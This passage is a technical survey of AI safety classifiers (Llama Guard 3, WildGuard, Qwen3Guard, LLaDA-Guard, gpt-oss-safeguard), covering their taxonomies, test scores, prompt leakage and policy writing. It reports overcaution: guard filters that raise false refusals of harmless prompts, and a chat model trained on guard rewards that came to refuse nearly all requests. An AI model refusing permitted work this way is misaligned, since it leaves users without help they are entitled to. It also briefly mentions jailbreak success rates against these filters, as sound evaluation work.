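A case that combines threats with abuse of intimate images falls under two MLCommons hazards, because threats are non-violent crimes and abuse of intimate images is a sex-related crime. Vidgen and colleagues count non-violent crimes with a sexual component as sex-related. Meta's definitions for Llama Guard 3 include neither this rule nor image abuse, so the model could reasonably answer S2 (Non-Violent Crimes) where an MLCommons annotator would choose Sex-Related Crimes.

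Translating labels between the lists is therefore unreliable. Criminal Planning matches five of the seven hazards that Vidgen and colleagues compared with other taxonomies, and Non-Violent Crimes covers three of Meta's six categories. Some matches are also debatable. Vidgen and colleagues found no counterpart for child sexual exploitation in OpenAI's API, although it had a category for sexual content involving minors. Researchers can still compare guard models on whether they flag the blackmail request, but scores for similarly named categories may measure different things.

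### Filtering prompts, replies or both

Meta tested Llama Guard 3 as a filter around its largest chat model, Llama 3 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports how the filter changed the rates of unsafe replies (violations) and refusals of harmless prompts (false refusals), relative to the chat model alone.

| English | Violations | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Guard on prompts | −76% | +95% |
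| Guard on replies | −75% | +25% |
| Guard on both | −86% | +102% |

Filtering replies prevented about as many violations as filtering prompts, with roughly a quarter as many extra refusals. A prompt filter can block a suspicious request that the chatbot would have answered safely, while a reply filter judges the answer itself. In the seven other languages, using both filters cut violations by 48% (Italian) to 77% (German) and raised false refusals by 27% (Spanish) to 62% (Hindi).

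These percentages don't show how often either error occurred. If Llama 3 alone refused 5% of harmless prompts, filtering replies would raise that to 6.25%, and filtering both prompts and replies would raise it to about 10%. Meta did not publish the starting rates in this comparison, so an operator can't tell how many users would notice a difference.

Meta also broke down the English violations by category. It did not publish the counts, but the percentages suggest that the counts were very small. For hate, the reductions of 36%, 82% and 91% correspond to removing 4, 9 and 10 of 11 violations. The last column gives the smallest number of original violations that fits all three percentages.

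| Category | Guard on prompts | Guard on replies | Both | Smallest number that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child Sexual Exploitation | −53% | −47% | −59% | 17 |
| Defamation | −86% | −100% | −100% | 7 |
| Elections | −100% | −100% | −100% | Unclear |
| Hate | −36% | −82% | −91% | 11 |
| Indiscriminate Weapons | 0% | 0% | 0% | Unclear |
| Intellectual Property | −88% | −100% | −100% | 8 |
| Non-Violent Crimes | −80% | −80% | −100% | 5 |
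| Privacy | −40% | −60% | −60% | 5 |
| Sex-Related Crimes | −75% | −75% | −88% | 8 |
| Sexual Content | −100% | −100% | −100% | Unclear |
| Specialized Advice | −70% | −70% | −70% | 10 |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | −62% | −31% | −62% | 13 |
| Violent Crimes | −67% | −53% | −80% | 15 |

Multiples of these numbers would fit too, but percentages from large samples would rarely all match such small fractions. If the counts are this low, the table is a weak basis for ranking categories. The 0% for weapons may mean that Llama 3 produced no violations to remove.

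### Why operators switch categories off

Meta provided the category figures to help developers decide which categories to use. A medical assistant has to give medical advice, which S6 treats as a violation, and an adult fiction service may allow erotica. *AILuminate* calls specialised advice and sexual content "contextual" hazards because they are harmful only in some applications, and it lets users of the standard leave them out.

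Each extra category also adds a way for the guard to flag harmless text. An operator may prefer to drop a category that rarely matters in its product or that another system handles better. The software for Llama Guard 3 1B has a setting for this, and Meta's example uses it to turn off S6, which covers medical advice. Even with S6 off, the model may still flag a question about drug doses under Non-Violent Crimes.

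The Llama 3 tests show how many violations the guard prevented in each category, but give false refusals only for all categories together. A developer deciding whether to drop category S6 would therefore have to measure its false alarms on their own traffic.

### Named, trained and tested: the case of defamation

A claim that a guard model covers a category can mean any of three things:

- **Named:** the category is on the list that the model receives as input.
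- **Trained:** the training data contains labelled examples of it.
- **Tested:** someone has measured the model's accuracy on enough examples of it to give a reliable figure.

Llama Guard 3's default list includes defamation. This alone is a small improvement, because an operator could have added a line about defamation to the first Llama Guard.

For training data, Meta started from the original Llama Guard's English examples and added human and synthetic data for new categories. It has not made public how much of this data concerns defamation. The amount matters because a classifier needs enough examples of each category. To get enough for a small classifier, *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merged the 12 hazards of AILuminate into seven groups.

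"The mayor took bribes" is defamatory only if it is false. Plentiful training examples can teach a model to detect damaging claims about named people, but judging whether a claim is false requires facts that may be newer than the model's training data. Meta warns of this problem for defamation, intellectual property and elections, and recommends more complex systems where these harms matter most.

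There is very little test evidence on how well the guard catches defamation. Meta does not break down its main English result for replies, an F1 of 0.939, by category. The April 2024 MLCommons benchmark had prompts for only seven of its 13 hazards, and none for defamation. AILuminate later added 1,000 defamation prompts to each of its two datasets, but these measure how chatbots behave, and a chatbot that answers them well produces no defamation for a guard to catch. The remaining evidence is the Llama 3 test, in which the guard may have caught all seven defamatory replies. A guard that misses one in four would still get that result 13% of the time.

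Strong overall scores can hide weak categories. Meta's tests of Llama Guard 4, which NVIDIA reproduces, weight the 13 MLCommons hazards equally. Llama Guard 4 has an English F1 of 61% on replies, 8 points above Llama Guard 3's score of about 53%. Llama Guard 3's fall from 94% in Meta's earlier test may not be due entirely to rare categories, because the two tests may differ in other ways, such as the share of harmful replies. On five public sets of replies that *ExpGuard* covers, Llama Guard 3 averaged 66.8, slightly below Llama Guard 2's 67.1, although Meta's own test showed a clear improvement.

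### Finance, medicine and law

*ExpGuard*, published in March 2026, tests guard models on harms they may miss because of technical language. Researchers at the Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank collected 2,646 technical terms, mainly by filtering Wikipedia page titles. GPT-4o wrote harmful and harmless prompts for each term. Three other language models then labelled every item as harmless or as one of 13 categories of harm, and the team kept only the items that at least two models labelled the same way.

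The test set has 964 items on finance, 771 on medicine and 540 on law. Three bank employees checked the finance labels and agreed closely with the models (a kappa of 0.89 for prompts). They could see the models' labels as they worked, which probably raised the agreement. No doctors or lawyers checked the medical or legal labels.

The table shows F1 scores out of 100. The Aegis-Guard scores are for the stricter version of Nvidia's fine-tuned Llama Guard. ShieldGemma is a guard model from Google.

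| Guard model | Finance prompts | Medical prompts | Legal prompts | All prompts | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 66.3 | 41.2 | 65.9 | 59.3 | 46.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 71.1 | 84.2 |
| Aegis-Guard | 84.8 | 77.7 | 85.7 | 82.9 | 87.2 |
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 84.4 | 77.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 2.4 | 38.5 | 11.8 | 17.3 | 9.3 |
| ExpGuard | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 | 93.3 | 92.7 |

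Missing categories explain little of Llama Guard 3's weak results on finance and law. In the full dataset, 97% of the harmful finance prompts and 91% of the harmful legal ones fall under fraud or criminal planning, and Llama Guard 3's list already includes fraud, scams and money laundering. In medicine, by contrast, about a quarter of the harmful prompts ask for unqualified professional advice, a category that Llama Guard 3 has and the first Llama Guard lacked. Between the two versions, F1 rose by 28 points on medical prompts, 8 on finance and less than 2 on law. This pattern suggests that the missing category lowered the first version's score on medical prompts, although the underlying language model also changed.

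Attacks on the guard models suggest that they lack the knowledge to detect some harms. When the researchers disguised harmful domain prompts with jailbreak techniques, such as writing them in cipher, Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard sometimes flagged more of them than when the prompts were undisguised. The researchers' explanation is that the guards missed the harm in the original wording but detected the signs of an attack.

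Training on domain examples helped ExpGuard classify prompts. ExpGuard starts from Qwen2.5-7B, a general decoder, and its training data includes 19,907 items on the three domains. Without these items, its F1 on the domain prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3, about the level of WildGuard. The list of categories in its input covers the same harms either way, so the drop came from removing the examples. On replies, F1 fell only from 92.7 to 92.0, perhaps because a reply that explains a fraud in detail is easier to recognise than a short request full of jargon.

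Those eight points probably overstate how much specialist knowledge the model gained. The training and test items came from the same process, so the model could also have learned GPT-4o's style and the labelling models' standard for harm. Some of the labels are doubtful, since two of the three labelling models marked a question about a standard wrist test for carpal tunnel syndrome as harmful. A version of ExpGuard with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 89.6 on the domain prompts, ahead of every general guard model in the comparison. It is unlikely to contain more knowledge of finance, medicine and law than WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters, so its lead probably comes largely from training on similar prompts and labels.

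## WildGuard and Qwen3Guard: judging the reply separately from the request

Suppose one user asks a chatbot how to make a bomb, and the chatbot refuses. Another asks how to deep-clean a bathroom, and the chatbot recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off a toxic gas. Only the second reply could hurt someone, even though the first request looks more dangerous.

A classifier that gives one verdict per conversation can't describe both cases. If it flags every conversation that has a harmful part, it flags both, and the developer can't tell in which one the chatbot behaved well. If it judges by the request alone, it flags the conversation where the chatbot refused and misses the one involving toxic gas. Llama Guard avoids this by judging prompts and replies in separate runs, but its labels still don't show whether the chatbot refused, which is the only difference between the last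 two rows of the table, on stopping a computer program.

| Request | Reply | Request harmful | Reply harmful | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a bomb | Declines | Yes | No | Yes |
| How to get a bathroom really clean | Recommends bleach with ammonia | No | Yes | No |
| How to kill a Python process | Declines, citing violence | No | No | Yes |
| How to kill a Python process | Gives the command | No | No | No |

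### WildGuard's three questions

WildGuard, which the Allen Institute for AI and two universities released in June 2024, answers all three questions in one output. Rao and colleagues compared eight other open tools, and none covered all three. WildGuard is a fine-tuned Mistral decoder with 7 billion parameters. It takes only the prompt and the reply as input, with no list of harms, and it doesn't name a category. An operator therefore can't change its policy by editing a list, which Llama Guard allows.

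Detecting refusals turned out to need its own training. Rao and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 to detect them by counting every reply it labelled safe as a refusal. Its F1 was 64.1 on replies to XSTest prompts, since a correct answer to a harmless question also counted as a refusal. A search for typical refusal phrases reached 71.0, WildGuard 92.8 and GPT-4 98.1. The hard cases include replies that comply but add warnings. An early prototype often mislabelled these, so the team had GPT-4 write more of them for the training data.

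The training set, WildGuardTrain, has 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompt-reply pairs. Most of the pairs come from 17,821 synthetic prompts, each of which appears once with a refusal and once with a compliant reply, so the model has to use the reply to tell the two apart.

The synthetic prompts cover 13 kinds of harm and include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The team turned many of these prompts into jailbreaks by combining two to seven tactics taken from real conversations. Messages from real users make up only 2% of the data, but leaving them out lowered F1 on ToxicChat, which reflects realistic traffic, by 10.3 points.

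GPT-4 checked the synthetic replies, and the team discarded or relabelled those that didn't match their intended labels. In an audit of 500 items, GPT-4's labels matched those of human annotators 92% of the time for prompt harm and 95% for refusal, but only 82% for reply harm. WildGuard is also weakest on reply harm, with an F1 of 75.4 on WildGuardTest, compared with 88.9 for prompt harm and 88.6 for refusal.

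Training on the three tasks together helped most with judging replies. A model trained only to judge replies averaged 76.4 on the public reply sets, while the model trained on all three averaged 82.4. On the public prompt sets, the difference was 0.1 points.

Rao and colleagues also used WildGuard to filter a chat model's prompts and replies. The share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, while the refusal rate for harmless prompts rose from 0% to 0.4%. With Llama Guard 2 as the filter, 53.1% of jailbreaks succeeded. WildGuard had an advantage in this test because the same method generated the jailbreaks and much of its training data.

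### Qwen3Guard and the "controversial" label

Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, released Qwen3Guard in 2025 in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. Qwen3Guard-Gen labels a prompt or a finished reply by generating the label as text, and Qwen3Guard-Stream labels a reply while the chatbot is still producing it.

For the bomb request, Qwen3Guard-Gen outputs "Unsafe" and the category Violent. For the refusal, it outputs "Safe", no category and "Refusal: Yes". Its other categories are non-violent illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violation and, for prompts only, jailbreaks. The model's input lists the categories, as Llama Guard's does, but the team tested only the standard list, so the tests don't show what happens when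 an operator edits it.

The main novelty is a third verdict, "controversial", for text that some applications would allow and others would forbid. Few training examples had this label, so the team generated it in four steps:

1. They split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. On half A they trained two models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples. The proportions affect how readily a model flags borderline text, so one model came out strict and the other loose.
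3. Both models labelled half B. Where they disagreed, the item became "controversial".
4. The team swapped the halves and repeated the process.

Zhao and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the second step. They write that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, but also that the strict model had the extra safe examples. In either case, "controversial" marks text close to the models' boundary between safe and unsafe, and no human decided that reasonable policies differ on that text.

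An operator can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Much like choosing between two thresholds on a score, this changes how cautious the guard is but doesn't let the operator describe a new kind of harm.

### Results in strict and loose mode

The table compares F1 scores for the 8B model and WildGuard. The two averages for each mode are calculated from the individual scores that Zhao and colleagues report.

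| Test set | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard, strict | Qwen3Guard, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 70.8 | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 72.1 | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis (prompts) | 89.4 | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Average of seven prompt sets | 85.8 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Average of seven reply sets | 79.9 | 83.6 | 82.4 |

The team's headline average of 90.0 for English prompts uses the better mode on each dataset. That is reasonable for an operator who can use labelled messages to find out which mode fits, but in zero-shot use nobody knows in advance which mode will score higher. With one mode throughout, Qwen3Guard is about level with WildGuard on prompts and slightly below PolyGuard, another 7B guard model, which averages 87.0. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports competitive scores for an encoder with a small fraction of the parameters.

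Qwen3Guard scores higher than WildGuard on replies, even without choosing its mode after seeing the results. Part of this lead comes from a test set that the Qwen team made from other models' reasoning, a kind of text that was in Qwen3Guard's training data. Without that set, the lead in strict mode shrinks from 3.7 points to 2.2.

The choice of mode also matters less for replies, where the two modes differ by at most about 6 points, compared with 15 for prompts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that dataset makers disagree about whether to block borderline requests at the start or let them through and rely on the chatbot to answer safely. If so, judging the reply avoids part of this disagreement.

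The 4B model detects refusals slightly better than WildGuard, with an F1 of 90.2 against 88.6 on WildGuardTest. It finds 98.4% of the refusals, but about one in six replies it labels as a refusal is not a refusal.

A training experiment shows why developers need this refusal label. The team trained a small chat model, Qwen3-4B, with rewards for replies that Qwen3Guard judged safe. With written reasoning turned off, the share of replies that another Qwen model rated safe rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, but the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the team added a penalty for refusals and a reward for helpfulness, 86.5% of replies were rated safe and the refusal rate was 5.3%. A guard that measured only harm would have ranked the first trained version higher, even though it was nearly useless.

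Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but its prompt test covers only about 40, and Chinese and English make up almost half of its 1.19 million training samples. On the 30 less common languages in the test, the 8B model averages 83.9 in strict mode but 43.9 in loose mode. WildGuard, which was not trained for multilingual use, scores 37.5.

Qwen3Guard can also support a language without fitting local norms. *TWGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard model for Taiwan, examined 21 harmless prompts that Qwen3Guard flagged in strict mode and found that 18 concerned politics. One asked for a neutral analysis of the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. Qwen3Guard's written definition of politically sensitive topics covers only deliberate falsehoods, so the model seems to have learned a broader rule from its training labels.

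False-positive rates depend heavily on which harmless text is used in the test. *Exstill* (2026) reports rates between 17.8% and 29.2% for two Qwen3Guard models on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reports rates below 1% for Qwen3Guard-Gen on five sets of ordinary harmless data, even in strict mode.

### Labelling a reply token by token

Qwen3Guard-Stream can flag harmful text before the reply is complete. It uses two classification heads on the decoder's last layer instead of generating a verdict as text. One head labels the prompt once it is complete, and the other labels the reply after every token.

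Decoders suit this task well because later tokens don't affect earlier ones. The model can keep its previous computations and process only the new token, whereas an ordinary encoder would have to process the whole text again.

Training Qwen3Guard-Stream requires a label for every token, but the team had labels only for whole replies. To find where a reply becomes harmful, they cut it off after each token and had several language models continue it. Qwen3Guard-Gen then classified the completed versions. If it labeled at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, a large Qwen model checked whether the text up to the cut, without any continuation, was already unsafe. The team gave the reply's original label to the first token that met both conditions and to every token after it.

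The second check is there because a harmless opening can make a harmful continuation likely. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi with "Sure! Here is how". Most continuations would contain instructions, but these words contain none, so the boundary should come when the instructions start.

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard flags a reply only after it labels two consecutive tokens unsafe or controversial, which prevents some false alarms. On average, it scores about two points lower than Qwen3Guard-Gen. In 86% of 813 test replies, its first flag fell within the sentence where human annotators said the harm began. It did worse when the chatbot's written reasoning came before the answer, catching the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 cases.

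Zhao and colleagues also connected the 4B streaming guard to software that, after a flag, deletes the latest part of a reply and has the chatbot try again, up to five times. For Qwen3-4B without written reasoning, the share of safe replies rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens.

### How much of the reply a classifier needs

Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained specifically for unfinished replies. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (October 2026), Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues tested how well classifiers without such training can use unfinished replies. The study also shows how guard models perform on a definition of harm other than their own.

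The researchers gave 6,000 prompts to seven open chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and kept 41,944 replies. Although 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, only 3.66% of the replies were harmful. There were 509 prompts that drew a harmful reply from at least one model, and 18 of those drew one from all seven. A filter that blocked every prompt labeled malicious would therefore have mostly blocked conversations in which the reply was harmless.

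The labels for prompts and replies agreed in only 50.46% of cases, but harmful requests predict harmful replies better than this figure suggests. About 84% of the malicious prompts come from collections of prompt injections, where "malicious" means that the prompt tries to override the chatbot's instructions, even if it doesn't ask for anything dangerous.

The study also created its own reply labels. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model, labeled each reply by whether it complied with a malicious intent. Two people checked 1,050 of the pairs. They agreed with each other on 92.6%, and with Gemini on 95.4% and 92.6%. Few replies were harmful, so their counts could still differ widely despite this agreement. One person marked 161 replies as harmful and the other 103. Gemini marked 163, so its standard was close to that of the person who marked more.

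The researchers tested five classifiers before and after fine-tuning them on about 30,000 of the pairs. Only Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were built to judge replies. Of the other three, the DeBERTa model detects prompt injections, Prompt-Guard-2 also screens prompts, and LAYA is a decision model built on an encoder. The table shows F1 on the harmful class, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the middle column, the researchers trained the classifiers on prompts with replies but withheld the replies during the test.

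| Classifier | Zero-shot, with reply | Fine-tuned, reply withheld | Fine-tuned, with reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 (encoder) | 0.145 | 0.528 | 0.695 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (encoder) | 0.445 | 0.543 | 0.675 |
| LAYA (encoder) | 0.110 | 0.538 | 0.654 |
| Llama Guard 3 (decoder) | 0.250 | 0.132 | 0.807 |
| WildGuard (decoder) | 0.596 | 0.536 | 0.655 |

With the reply included, F1 ranged from 0.11 to 0.60 zero-shot and from 0.65 to 0.81 after fine-tuning. The low end of the zero-shot range is weak evidence about guard models for replies, because it comes from classifiers built for a different task. Llama Guard 3, a fairer example, caught 45% of the harmful replies, and about five in six of its flags were wrong. An operator with similar traffic would need to train it further, or at least set a better threshold, before using it.

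WildGuard did much better, probably because compliance with a harmful request is close to what it was trained to detect. It caught 74% of the harmful replies, and half of its flags were correct. Its precision was low because few of the replies were harmful. The published figures imply that it flagged only about 2.7% of the safe replies. With the same error rates, its F1 would have been about 0.83 if half of the replies had been harmful. Fine-tuning raised its AUPRC only from 0.615 to 0.685, whereas Llama Guard's rose from 0.252 to 0.885.

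Zero-shot performance on a new dataset thus depends largely on how closely its definition of harm matches the one the guard learned. The gains from fine-tuning partly reflect the same match, because Gemini labelled both the training data and the test data, so a classifier that repeated Gemini's mistakes would be marked correct. The results also don't favour decoders as a group. Llama Guard came first after fine-tuning, but WildGuard was not clearly better than the encoders. Mishra and colleagues don't rank these other four models because their confidence intervals overlap.

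To see how early in a reply harm can be detected, the researchers gave the fine-tuned classifiers the first 10% of each reply, then 20%, and so on. At 30%, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of the AUPRC they achieved with the full reply. Llama Guard's AUPRC rose from 0.05 with none of the reply to 0.78 at 30% and 0.885 at 100%. For the other four classifiers, most of the gain came from the first 10%.

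One likely reason is that a chatbot's first words often show whether it will comply. "I can't help with" is easy to distinguish from "Sure! Here is how", so the early signal may largely be refusal detection. That signal would be weaker for the bathroom reply, which starts like any other cleaning advice, and an attacker could weaken it by asking the chatbot to begin with harmless text. In live use, the length of a reply also isn't known in advance, so a system can't tell when 30% of it has been generated. Mishra and colleagues did not test a complete system that stops replies, so it is unknown how many safe replies one would cut off.

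### Asking which label better explains the text

Most guard models read a conversation and predict a verdict, but LLaDA-Guard does the reverse. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built it on LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Such a model learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text from the words on both sides, so it can generate text like a decoder while attending in both directions like an encoder.

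To judge a reply, LLaDA-Guard takes the prompt and the label "unsafe" as context, hides about 15% of the reply's tokens, and computes how probable the original tokens are. It then does the same with the label "safe". The score is the difference between the two results:

s = log p(reply | prompt, unsafe) − log p(reply | prompt, safe)

If the estimated log-probability of the reply is −40 given the label "unsafe" and −42 given "safe", then s is 2. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, this means an 88% probability of "unsafe", the same as for a difference of 2 between logits. To judge a prompt, the model hides parts of the prompt instead.

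The rationale is that this score depends on tokens throughout the text, whereas a verdict can rest on one suspicious phrase. The score takes more computation because, by default, the model averages over three random selections of hidden tokens for each of two labels. That requires six evaluations, while an ordinary guard needs one.

### Prompt leakage

Prompt leakage occurs when a harmful prompt influences the verdict on a harmless reply. For example, Llama Guard's verdicts on blank replies depended strongly on the prompt. Lek and colleagues tested for leakage by attaching each of 250 safe replies to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one. A guard that judged only the reply would give the same verdict both times. The table shows how much the share of "unsafe" verdicts rose with the unsafe prompt.

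| Guard model | Rise in "unsafe" verdicts, percentage points |
|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 0.0 |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 |
| Granite Guardian | 14.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 |
| WildGuard | 30.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 |

WildGuard's result is surprising because its training data pairs the same prompts with different replies. But most of the safe replies to harmful prompts in that data are refusals, so WildGuard may have learned to label any other reply to a harmful prompt as harmful. That rule would usually be right, but it would fail when a chatbot answers safely without refusing.

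Lek and colleagues attribute the low leakage of ShieldGemma and Nvidia's NemoGuard to separate instructions for prompts and replies. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3Guard also has separate instructions and leaks the most. The researchers ran it in strict mode, which may have contributed. Qwen3Guard's instructions define a reply as controversial if context could make it risky, and an unsafe prompt is such a context.

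ShieldGemma's zero is also less impressive than it looks, because two of its three sizes had an F1 below 30 on SafeRLHF replies at the study's threshold, and a guard that flags very little has few verdicts to change. NemoGuard is a better example of low leakage, with an F1 of 92.4 on the same set. It is a decoder that predicts verdicts in the usual way, so low leakage doesn't require LLaDA-Guard's method.

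The test may also overstate leakage somewhat, because it would penalize a guard for correctly changing its label when a new question made the same reply harmful.

### LLaDA-Guard's accuracy and calibration

Lek and colleagues compared the guards on six datasets that LLaDA-Guard had not trained on, three of prompts and three of replies. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the six datasets and PHTest. The last column shows the share of PHTest's harmless prompts that each guard flagged.

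| Guard model | F1 | AUPRC | Calibration error | PHTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 84.9 | 92.7 | 0.0875 | 12.1% |
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 92.7 | 0.1091 | 23.0% |
| NemoGuard | 83.2 | 90.6 | 0.1263 | 19.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 82.8 | 94.1 | 0.1384 | 19.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.1 | 87.3 | 0.0951 | 5.2% |

LLaDA-Guard has the highest F1, but it leads WildGuard by only 0.08 points, and its lead over Qwen3Guard depends on scoring Qwen3Guard in strict mode. With the loose-mode scores that the Qwen team reports for ToxicChat and OpenAI's set, Qwen3Guard's average would be about 87. Choosing loose mode for those two sets uses knowledge of the test labels, which inflates Qwen3Guard's average, but its higher AUPRC also shows that it ranks messages better.

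LLaDA-Guard's stronger results are on calibration and false alarms. Its calibration error of 0.0875 is well below Qwen3Guard's 0.1384, and it flags about half as many harmless PHTest prompts as WildGuard. Qwen3Guard's two largest errors are on OpenAI's set and PHTest, where its strict mode flags many messages that the datasets count as safe. Part of its calibration error therefore comes from the difference between its policy and the datasets' policies. Llama Guard 3, which predicts a verdict in the usual way, has a calibration error of 0.0951, close to LLaDA-Guard's.

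When LLaDA-Guard predicted a verdict directly, using the same weights, its average F1 over five datasets was 4.1 points lower than when it compared labels. This doesn't establish that comparing labels is the better method, because the model had been trained for that comparison. A fairer test would be to train a second LLaDA model to give verdicts on the same 40,000 examples.

All of these tests are in English and use fixed safe and unsafe labels. Lek and colleagues did not test custom policies, so LLaDA-Guard's zero-shot results cover new datasets but not new categories.

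## gpt-oss-safeguard: reasoning from a written policy

The guard models described so far learned their developers' definitions of harm, and an operator with different rules could at most edit a list of categories. On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released two open models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, for operators who want to write the whole policy. Each model takes a policy and a message, writes out its reasoning about whether the message breaks the policy, and then gives a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with a traditional classifier, which has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples.

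OpenAI made both models by fine-tuning its open gpt-oss reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger model has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion for each token, while the smaller has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion. The operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

Some other guards also accept a policy. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, compared 11 moderation tools and found three designed to accept a policy: gpt-oss-safeguard, IBM's Granite Guardian and a research model called STAND-Guard. The CoPE model has 9 billion parameters and labels content under a supplied policy without writing any reasoning. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports mixed results on whether reasoning makes labels more accurate.

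Giving a policy to a guard trained on a fixed list may achieve little. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 4 on 1,000 random Bluesky posts. Its F1 was 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model Meta built it from, and supplying Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. The exact scores mean little, because Meta designed Llama Guard for chats and only 27 of the posts were unsafe. Still, the result suggests that training on one list can weaken a model's ability to follow other rules.

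### How OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner

gpt-oss-safeguard is an open version of an approach that OpenAI first developed for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool with reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks. The model receives a policy and some content, writes its reasoning and gives a label. It earns a reward if the label matches the judgment of human experts, and training then makes the kind of reasoning that led to rewarded labels more likely. The experts only have to supply labels, because the model finds its own way of reasoning towards them.

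If the training tasks cover many policies, the model can't earn the reward by memorising one definition of harm. Meta deleted categories from Llama Guard's training examples for the same reason, but those examples never contained a new rule. OpenAI does not say how many policies or expert judgments it used to train Safety Reasoner, so it is hard to judge how varied the training was.

The written reasoning helps a developer find out why a message received the wrong label, but it can be unreliable. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) says the company put no direct training pressure on these models' reasoning. The reasoning may therefore contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy. A moderator should check it against the policy before quoting it to a user.

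OpenAI can update Safety Reasoner's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a new model with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. But safety reasoning has accounted for as much as 16% of total compute in some launches, even though OpenAI first runs small classifiers in some domains to select what Safety Reasoner reviews.

### What a workable policy contains

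OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the online-safety group ROOST, recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria for what is and isn't a violation, and four to six short examples close to the boundary between the two. The policy should state the output format near the top and again before the examples. It should avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", specify which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person. The models can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens work best.

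Here is a short invented policy for a homework app used by teenagers:

> **Instructions.** Label the message under this policy. Answer with one word: ALLOW, BLOCK or REVIEW.
>
> **Definitions.** A "vape" is any e-cigarette, refill or part, with or without nicotine. "Hiding" means concealing one's own vaping from a parent, carer or teacher.
>
> **Criteria.** BLOCK requests for help with buying, using or hiding a vape. ALLOW questions about health, the law or quitting. If a message fits both, answer BLOCK. If it may be about hiding but the user may not have vaped, answer REVIEW.
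>
> **Examples.** Answer with one word. "Which shops sell vapes without ID?" BLOCK. "Does vaping make you slower at running?" ALLOW. "I vaped at lunch, how do I stop my teacher noticing?" BLOCK. "My friend's vape leaked on my bag. Will my dad think it's mine?" REVIEW.

A user writes: "How long does vape smell stay on a hoodie? Mum's picking me up at four." A policy that covered only questions about how to buy or use a vape would allow this message. The rule about hiding is relevant because the user seems to want the smell gone before their mother arrives. But the user may only have stood next to friends who were vaping, so the right answer is REVIEW. If the moderators get too many such cases, they can change the last criterion to ALLOW and run the same model again.

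Even the sample spam policy in OpenAI's guide has flaws. It defines severity levels 0, 2, 3 and 4, but one rule lowers the severity by one level if a case is unclear, which turns a 2 into an undefined 1. The policy also asks for "VALID" or "INVALID" in one place and a pair of codes in another, contrary to the guide's own advice on output formats.

Writing detailed rules is worth the effort. When Majumdar and colleagues gave general models specific rules and exceptions in addition to the names and descriptions of Bluesky's labels, the share of posts flagged roughly halved and F1 rose by up to 25%. But the models may not use everything in a long policy. When two models had to cite the Bluesky rules behind their decisions, each left about half of the 177 rules uncited, though some of those rules may not have applied to any of the posts.

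Small changes in wording can also change the labels, as Chakrabarti and colleagues note from earlier research, so a developer needs to test each new version. In March 2026, OpenAI published six ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists their subjects:

- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
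- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

OpenAI describes the policies in its *Teen Safety Policy Pack* as a starting point that developers should adapt. The pack includes a test dataset for each policy, and OpenAI tells developers to run it before they release a changed version. Writing a policy removes the need for labelled training data, but an operator still needs some labelled examples to test whether the policy works.

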